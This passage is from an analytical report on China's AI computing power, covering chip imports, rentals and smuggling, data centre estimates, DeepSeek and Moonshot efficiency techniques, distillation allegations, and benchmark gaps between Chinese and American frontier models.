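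Anyone can download the weights and rent a suitable GPU for a few hours, so it would cost little to disprove the central claims. DePue took a considerable risk if he published results he had reason to doubt. The Vanguard found no comment from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Ant Group. Their silence is weak evidence, since a company that had rented its chips legally might also prefer not to discuss them while the US government was tightening the rules.

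The study also covers only models with published weights, which excludes ByteDance's leading models and Alibaba's closed ones. For those, the best evidence is still Carnegie's judgment that both companies trained mainly on Nvidia chips abroad.

### Claims of training on Chinese chips

Most of the evidence of DeepSeek's work with Huawei concerns inference. DeepSeek's published Ascend software serves a finished model, which can run on an Ascend whatever chip trained it, so the software doesn't show that V4 was trained on Ascends. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek had struggled with the performance of Huawei's chips, and adds that Blackwells have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to save computation. Patterns in the weights of V4-Flash and V4-Pro suggest that training started on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek might have used Ascends for a later stage,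 but the patterns are not evidence of that.

A leaked question-and-answer session with investors shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was paying attention to Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that the choice of chip matters because DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit number format that the 950 series supports but the older 910C does not support directly. DeepSeek has run finished models on 910Cs by converting the models to 8-bit whole numbers, but this method is less promising for training, which depends on very small adjustments to the weights.

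Tech Buzz China calculates that 4.5 to 5.1 of Huawei's Ascend 950-series chips equal one Blackwell. Replacing the 3,000 Blackwells estimated for V4-Pro would take about 13,500 to 15,300 of them. That is less than 5% of the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so Huawei could probably supply enough chips for one such run. It would be harder to keep that many working together for weeks with Huawei's less mature software. Liang's remarks to investors are not evidence that DeepSeek has done this.

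Among the notable developers in Hugging Face's survey, Zhipu has the best-documented record of training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yet the newest Zhipu model in DePue's study fits the pattern of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Both findings can be correct, since Zhipu may have trained different models on different chips. Its disclosure shows that it can train some kind of model on Huawei hardware, but not that it trained the whole GLM family that way.

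Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, said it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, so the term could cover Huawei's Ascend, Google's TPU or a chip of Meituan's own. Soha reports that Meituan developed the hardware itself, but Mahadik doesn't mention this. Huawei calls its large systems "SuperPoDs", which makes it a plausible supplier.

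If Meituan's statement is accurate, a Chinese company has already trained a large language model without Nvidia GPUs. Outsiders can do little to check the claim. Finding no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0 would be consistent with it, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has no recoverable pattern either. The claim would be much stronger if Meituan named the chip and published its training logs.

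## How much computing power Chinese developers have in total

Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2026, according to two estimates that ChinaTalk published in April. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic 1.19 million at the end of 2025, which together is slightly more than the Chinese total. Other estimates for China are much lower, mainly because they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

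### A count of chips

For the first estimate, ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented:

| Channel | H100e | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed and other legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2020 to early 2026 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| Domestic | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | To early 2026; some makers only to June 2025 |
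| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Early 2026 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

H20s make up nearly half of the legal imports. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei's Ascends account for 78% of the domestic total. Alibaba's T-Head comes second with 470,000 chips, which add only about 70,000 H100e.

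The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. China's compute would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a narrower range of 2.2 to 4 million.

The rented figure could be further off than its range suggests. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million of the American clouds' 16 million H100e, after subtracting the share rented by American AI developers. The upper bound is very unlikely because those clouds have many other customers, but no public record rules out a figure well above one million.

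### An estimate from workloads

ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from what Chinese companies do with their chips. ChinaTalk calculated it in five steps:

- **Inference:** answering all requests takes 237,000 H100e working without a break.
- **Idle time:** chips that serve requests are busy about 55% of the time, so companies need 431,000.
- **Training:** all Chinese developers together use 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works for about 2,336 hours a year, so this takes 128,000 H100e.
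- **Minimum fleet:** 431,000 + 128,000 is about 558,000, allowing for rounding.
- **Total fleet:** only 20% of all chips are at work at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk based its training figure on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, and raised that number by half in case DeepSeek had understated it. It then assumed several such runs a year at five large companies, and fewer at ten smaller companies and five state or military bodies.

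The two writers compared results only after finishing, so neither adjusted a number to fit the other's. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the second result depends heavily on the 20% used in the last step. That figure comes from conversations and from ranges other people had suggested. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to adjust for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, about 271,000 H100e are in use at a given moment, 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives a total of only 1.4 million. The published total would be right if 20% meant the share of chips installed in working clusters. That seems unlikely, because four out of five chips would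 then be out of service while buyers in China were paying three times the previous year's price for an H200.

The two estimates may not cover the same chips. The second is described as the stock of chips China has acquired, while the first includes a million H100e that Chinese companies only rent. Without the rented chips, the first estimate is 1.8 million H100e.

Official Chinese statistics can help check that smaller number. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports 788 exaFLOPS of 16-bit computing capacity in June 2025. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this is roughly 800,000 H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first article cites a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of the year. If that figure is also for 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which is close to 1.8 million. However, the official figure doubled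 in six months, and the research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaFLOPS, so officials may have changed what they count.

### China's share of the world total

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20 million. Epoch AI's import data, published in October 2026, puts only about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The other 18% is elsewhere, including in Southeast Asian data centres that serve Chinese customers. The import data counts a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia as Malaysian, while ChinaTalk counts it as Chinese. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's share falls to 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

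Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a still lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips as well as rented ones, and counts no Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of the world total. The two estimates are close partly because ChinaTalk took many of its chip numbers from Epoch AI.

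*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave an older, higher estimate of China's share that is still cited, 15% compared with about 75% for the United States. Its data covered about 500 large systems rather than all chips sold, and recorded where each system was located, which does not show who used it.

Computing power is concentrated in particular companies as well as particular countries. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all of China, though it rents some of that capacity to other companies.

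China's total grew during 2026. Adding the year's expected domestic production (1.1 million), licensed H200s (about 0.1 million) and growth in rentals (0.2 million) to ChinaTalk's April figure gives 4.2 million. If smugglers also brought in the 276,000 chips that IFP assumed, and these were as powerful on average as those smuggled in 2025, the total would be about 4.7 million. IFP's own total for 2026 is 4.6 million, while ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 6 million. Reaching 6 million would require far more smuggling, perhaps on the scale that SemiAnalysis alleged in November.

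Even 4.7 million H100e would give China a smaller share of the world's computing power than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, it reached about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and China's share fell from 14% to 9%.

### What one company can use

Many companies share the national total, and Epoch AI's ownership data put all Chinese buyers in a single category, so they don't show how much each company has. A company with a fifth of the 2.8 million H100e would have had 560,000, less than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American frontier developers, used at the end of 2025. It would have needed 62% of the total to match OpenAI. In ChinaTalk's workload estimate, about a third of inference goes to recommender systems, surveillance, military work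 and industrial systems rather than to chatbots and other language models.

Satellite images provide better evidence about individual sites. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment, and judges whether a building is in use by looking for moving fans, water vapour and parked cars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The table compares this site with two other Chinese sites and with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

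| Site | Chips | H100e | Power for computing | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 141,000 H100e in early 2028 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 388,000 in late 2027 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | None given |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

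In November 2026 Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. That comparison uses the figure of 1.11 million H100e from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A more recent version of Epoch AI's directory lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which would lower the percentage to 5.5%.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if Horinger were 1.4 times as large as estimated and Colossus 2 were smaller by the same factor, Horinger would have only a seventh of the American site's compute.

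Part of the gap comes from the chips. Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100e from each megawatt and Horinger about 480, so Huawei would need about 2.5 times as much electricity to run a site with the same computing power.

China's largest known site is the campus described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. It is also in Inner Mongolia and has 1.5 times Horinger's computing power. Its size implies about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs, a quarter of all those in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but calls this speculative. The campus reached its present size in December 2025. Colossus 1, an earlier SpaceXAI data centre, passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the world's largest sites. By this measure, China's largest known site was 10 to 15 months behind. The size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven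 months.

The Alibaba site's apparent size depends heavily on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site draws as much power as Horinger, but it counts for less than half as much compute because it uses H20 chips. The difference would be much smaller for answering users' requests.

Some developers are planning far larger sites. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* cites a Bloomberg report that Zhipu has finished a one-gigawatt data centre and switched part of it on. At the Ulanqab campus's ratio of compute to power, the full site would hold about 550,000 H100e, or over 60% of what Huawei was expected to make in 2026, so Zhipu is unlikely to fill it soon. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* reports that DeepSeek is developing a site of the same size in Ulanqab and expects to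 open part of it by the end of 2027.

Many Chinese clusters are much smaller. In April 2026 Alibaba and China Telecom opened one with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, which Quartz (2026) describes as the first of that scale in the region around Guangzhou and Hong Kong. Based on ChinaTalk's average for T-Head chips, it would have about as much computing power as 1,500 H100s. Meituan claims a larger cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China.

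### Why scattered chips suit small runs

A training run that needs 100,000 H100e for one month would take ten months on a cluster of 10,000 H100e. A developer with ten such clusters in different cities could finish ten smaller experiments in a month, but it could not easily combine the clusters to finish the large run sooner.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because of the traffic between them. During training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, every exchange moves about 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds to carry that from one city to another, and the chips might have to wait. Inside one building, thousands of faster links carry the data in parallel. Developers can exchange corrections less often, but the copies of the model at different sites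 then diverge.

China's stock of chips also mixes A100s from 2020, H20s, smuggled Blackwells and several brands of Chinese chip. The slowest chips in a training run delay the others, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different code. Both problems affect inference much less.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because the heavy data traffic stays inside the rented data centre. ChinaTalk doubted this in April, citing the delay in sending data across borders. A reader objected that such delays should not be a barrier to training, and ChinaTalk's later estimate includes rented chips in the compute available for frontier training.

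The size of individual sites has probably not limited the best-known Chinese models so far. DePue's rough estimate of 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3 equals about 11,000 H100e, and Horinger has seven times that much compute. Site size would become a limit if a Chinese developer wanted to train at the scale Colossus 2 allows. American developers don't have whole sites to themselves either, since SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

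### How soon a halt would show

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in November 2026, but this will barely change the total of 4.7 million H100e. At most about 130,000 H200s had been sold, less than 3% of that total, and the chips that arrived still work. Nvidia's first full quarter after the halt runs from February to April 2027, so its sales figures will not reflect the whole effect until about May. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery. China's working capacity could therefore keep growing for a while after deliveries end.

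The halt matters more for the chips that China might have received. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would increase China's computing power by about an eighth. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

Ending rentals could cut Chinese developers' computing power by 1 to 1.2 million H100e, up to a quarter of the total, within days. The largest drop could come around 17 February 2027, the licence deadline for existing rentals, unless BIS approves most applications.

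Epoch AI's import and ownership data would not show that drop, because no chip changes country or owner when a Malaysian data centre replaces a Chinese customer with a Japanese one. ChinaTalk's total would show it only after researchers found out what happened at each site or BIS published its licence decisions.

Rented compute would have a fairly small effect on China's share of world compute at the end of 2027. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 125 million H100e by then. IFP's forecast of 8.8 million H100e for China, which includes rented compute, would be 7% of that total. Without rented compute, China's share would be 5%.

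## Getting more from less computing power

Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, so they gain a great deal from methods that need less of it. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in technical reports and publish the resulting model weights, so outsiders can check many of the details. Most of the savings come from using fewer weights for each token, storing less data for long texts, calculating with numbers that have fewer bits, and keeping chips busy while data moves between them.

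### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3's router picks 8 of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), and Kimi K3's picks 16 of 896. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight used, so V3 needed about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The saving is smaller compared with a dense model of equal quality, because a dense model of V3's size would probably perform better.

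The table uses figures from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The last column shows the product of active weights and training tokens, relative to V3's.

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Active share | Training tokens | Training arithmetic (V3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 1 |
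| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Not given | Unknown |

V4-Flash needed about a quarter less arithmetic than V3. Before post-training, it still scored higher than V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek ran. Better training data probably contributed to this, along with better design. DeepSeek also used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model, V4-Pro, which took three times as much arithmetic as V3.

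Mixture-of-experts does not save memory, because any token may be routed to any expert, so the chips must keep all the experts in memory. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems that link at least 64 accelerators.

### Compressed and sparse attention

As a model generates text, its attention layers use information from earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing this information, the chip stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in a cache, which grows with the text and takes up scarce high-bandwidth memory. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's numbers into one short list and reconstructs them from that list when needed.

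V4 also combines neighbouring tokens. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses two kinds of attention layer:

- **Compressed sparse attention:** the layer merges every 4 tokens into one entry, which gives 250,000 entries, and then reads only the 1,024 that seem most relevant.
- **Heavily compressed attention:** the layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of the roughly 7,800 that result.

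Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, so the model keeps recent detail. At this length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The savings are largest for very long texts, such as those coding agents build up over hours of work.

K3 uses a different method. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of its 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size however long the text gets. The other 24 keep a cache that grows with the text, and they use a version of DeepSeek's latent attention. Both companies' methods suit Chinese chips because a smaller cache needs less of the memory that Huawei struggles to obtain.

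### Low-precision arithmetic

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The main risk is rounding error, because one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values scaled with it. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling numbers in small groups.

The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers, which led to errors of up to nearly 2% in a test that added 4,096 products at a time. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It tested the whole method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, and their average prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error for 16-bit versions.

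V4 and K3 store expert weights as 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit ones. DeepSeek says that this does not yet speed up multiplication, because the weights are still multiplied by 8-bit numbers, but that future chips could do the work about a third more efficiently.

### Code for slow links

The expert that processes a token is often on another chip. During V3's training, moving tokens between chips would have taken about as long as the calculations, leaving the chips idle roughly half the time. H800s in the same server could exchange 160 gigabytes per second, but H800s in different servers could exchange only 50.

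DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The token crossed the slow connection to each server once, then travelled over the faster links inside it. To hide the transfer delay, a scheduling method called DualPipe ran two pieces of the job side by side, so a chip could calculate for one while transferring data for the other. DeepSeek still reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, for this traffic.

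DeepSeek's code is the clearest case of software weakening a particular US control. It recovered much of the performance that the H800 had lost to the 2022 limit on link speed.

For V4, DeepSeek combined calculation and data transfer in a single program, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. DeepSeek tested this on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It calculates that V4-Pro's expert layers need one gigabyte per second of link speed between chips for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix already provides 400 gigabytes per second to each of its older 910C chips, so link speed should not be the main obstacle to running such a model within one Huawei system.

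### What the V3 training run cost

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost from the hours its chips worked:

- **Pre-training:** 14.8 trillion tokens × 180,000 H800 hours per trillion = 2,664,000 hours
- **Training on longer texts:** 119,000 hours
- **Post-training:** 5,000 hours
- **Total:** 2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5.576 million
- **Time on 2,048 chips:** 2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

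The number of hours is plausible because it does not require extraordinary hardware performance. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), or 343 trillion per second for each chip, which is 17% of the H800's rated 8-bit speed.

The $5.6 million covers one successful run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs used to choose the design, methods and data. It also leaves out staff costs and the separate reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. The $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid for its cluster.

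OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute budget in 2024. If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's budget, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost about $56 million. That is still far below OpenAI's $5 billion, but comparing the two totals is fairer than comparing V3's final run alone with OpenAI's total.

Later Chinese models are not necessarily cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts R1, DeepSeek's low-cost reasoning model, with Kimi K3, which Moonshot did not price as a discount product. K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens.

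### Whether efficiency undoes the controls

If a method halves the compute everyone needs for training, a developer with ten times the chips stays just as far ahead in effective compute. Published methods spread quickly. Moonshot uses a form of DeepSeek's latent attention, and both companies train with versions of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights. Mistral's Large 4, like the Chinese models, uses only about 5% of its weights at a time. American developers can copy these methods too, but they publish less about their own leading models, so Chinese developers have less to copy from them.

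Some methods help a restricted developer more than its rivals. DeepSeek's code for slow links between chips is less useful to a company with faster links, and cache compression matters most where memory is scarce. These methods can narrow the gap between two companies' chip fleets, but they do not help a company that needs more chips to run more experiments.

Efficiency weakens the controls more if their purpose is to deny China a particular ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute needed today would have enough in about two years. The leaders would have moved on by then, but the developer would have the ability the controls were meant to deny it.

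Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning more improvement from the same compute. K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3. If the claim is accurate, Moonshot seems to have improved at about the normal rate for the field.

Chip shortages probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, but they did not give rise to all of their methods for saving compute. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used mixture-of-experts in its GShard translation model in 2020, two years before the chip controls. American companies also have reason to save compute because it is expensive.

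### How much compute new methods need

Controls could also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett examined 36 advances in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, he estimated how much total computation the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

Barnett then asked how many of those experiments would have been possible under a strict cap on computing power. Half needed no more than eight H100s, and half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, often because the method being tested was a faster way of doing the same mathematics and researchers only had to check its speed. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in methods.

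Large Chinese developers have far more than eight H100s, but the computation behind new advances is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical advance in 2028 would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which a company like Alibaba could still easily obtain.

The study is weaker evidence of how fast a developer can make discoveries. It counts the experiments that researchers published and leaves out most failed attempts, later tests at full scale, post-training and the secret methods of closed developers. Some of these omissions could mean that the true requirements are much higher than the study estimates, although researchers with fewer chips might also have found ways to run the same tests with less computing power.

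Suppose each test of an idea takes 1,000 H100s for a week and one idea in fifty works. A developer with 10,000 H100s for research could test 520 ideas a year and find about ten that work. A developer with 100,000 could test 5,200 and find about a hundred, if it had enough good ideas and researchers. Both have enough chips to run any one of these tests, but the larger developer learns much more because it can run more of them.

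Some problems also appear only in large models. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in error while training V4 and traces them to extreme values in the expert layers. It found two fixes that worked but could not fully explain why. A developer that has enough computing power for only a few large runs has fewer chances to find such problems before its final run. Export controls are therefore more likely to reduce the number and scale of Chinese experiments than to stop Chinese researchers from finding new methods.

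### What distillation can transfer

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer reuse the results of someone else's training. It is also a standard way for companies to improve their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match the probabilities the specialists gave to every possible next token.

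A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text, which contains much less information. That text can still provide worked examples of how to break down a problem, when to use a tool or how to correct a mistake. Producing such examples from scratch would take expert staff or many rounds of trial and error.

A developer that uses distillation still needs a capable model of its own to train on the examples, and chips to serve users. Distillation does not give it the original model's weights or training code. A company that relies only on distillation also needs another developer to stay ahead of it, although it can go further by adding its own research.

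Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the alleged distillation of Claude. If each contained 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 80 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Flash. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, which took under 0.2% of the chip hours used to train V3.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

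OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's progress rested on "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) gives its figures:

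| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding agents, tool use, multi-step reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges, so distilling Claude probably explains little of DeepSeek's progress, though it may also have learned from OpenAI's models. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on technical records and on similar observations by unnamed industry partners. It acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method but says the three companies broke its terms of service.

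On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made a new accusation of large-scale distillation against Moonshot at the end of September.

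The developers have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations by late February, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). CNN also sought comment from MiniMax and Moonshot for that report, which included no reply from either. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot attributes the model's efficiency to changes in design, training and data, and does not mention American models as a source.

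Researchers objected that there was no evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to make K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Those innovations are real, since anyone can inspect K3's design in the published files, but they do not rule out distillation, because a developer can build an original model and still train it on answers from Claude.

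Most of the public evidence consists of counts and attributions by Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold the records of who used their models and compete with the companies they accuse. Even complete records would show only what a company asked and received, not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the disputed examples, and only the developer has everything needed to do that. Resemblance between models is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because text written by Claude and ChatGPT is common on the web and can enter training data unintentionally.

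Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". Building the underlying model does require them, but the extra training can take little computing power. At V3's rate of 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens, one pass through 80 billion tokens would take 14,400 H800 hours, or about seven hours on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Chip controls can do little to prevent such a small training job, so stopping distillation depends mainly on how well American companies control access to their models.

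## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese frontier models

In 2026 most careful tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is a short gap for developers with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. But the gap does not show whether the US export controls worked. Chinese models might have trailed by less without them, or might trail for reasons unrelated to chips.

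### Measuring the gap in months

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the American frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long a Chinese developer will need to reach today's frontier. Nearly all published measurements are backward-looking. They change abruptly because the frontier moves only when someone releases a model. A Chinese model can look months closer to the frontier the day before a major American release than the day after.

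Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on this index by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it won at least 5% of these comparisons. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

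Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. The interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule the model can count as level with much newer ones. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

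Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. If an American company holds a model back for four months and a Chinese company publishes after one, comparing release dates understates the gap by three months.

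Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That average gap is longer than the one for open models, probably in part because Meta's Llama models were open but American. In April 2026 the gap was about the same for Chinese models as for open models, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6.

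### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

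The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests mathematics, science and programming. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, based on which models solved which tasks. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it ten times out of eleven.

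CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's model comparable to an American one from six months earlier.

| Test | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Frontier of about August 2025 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
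| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The British institute matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model in hacking as CAISI did. This second result is useful because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls. But GLM-5.2's gap ranges from four to almost seven months depending on the test, so a change of a month or two between studies is weak evidence that the gap is growing or shrinking.

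CAISI's programming results suggest that public tests overstate the ability of Chinese models. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning to the public test could explain this, or the test may have become too easy to separate strong models. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, every model it compared scored at least 95%.

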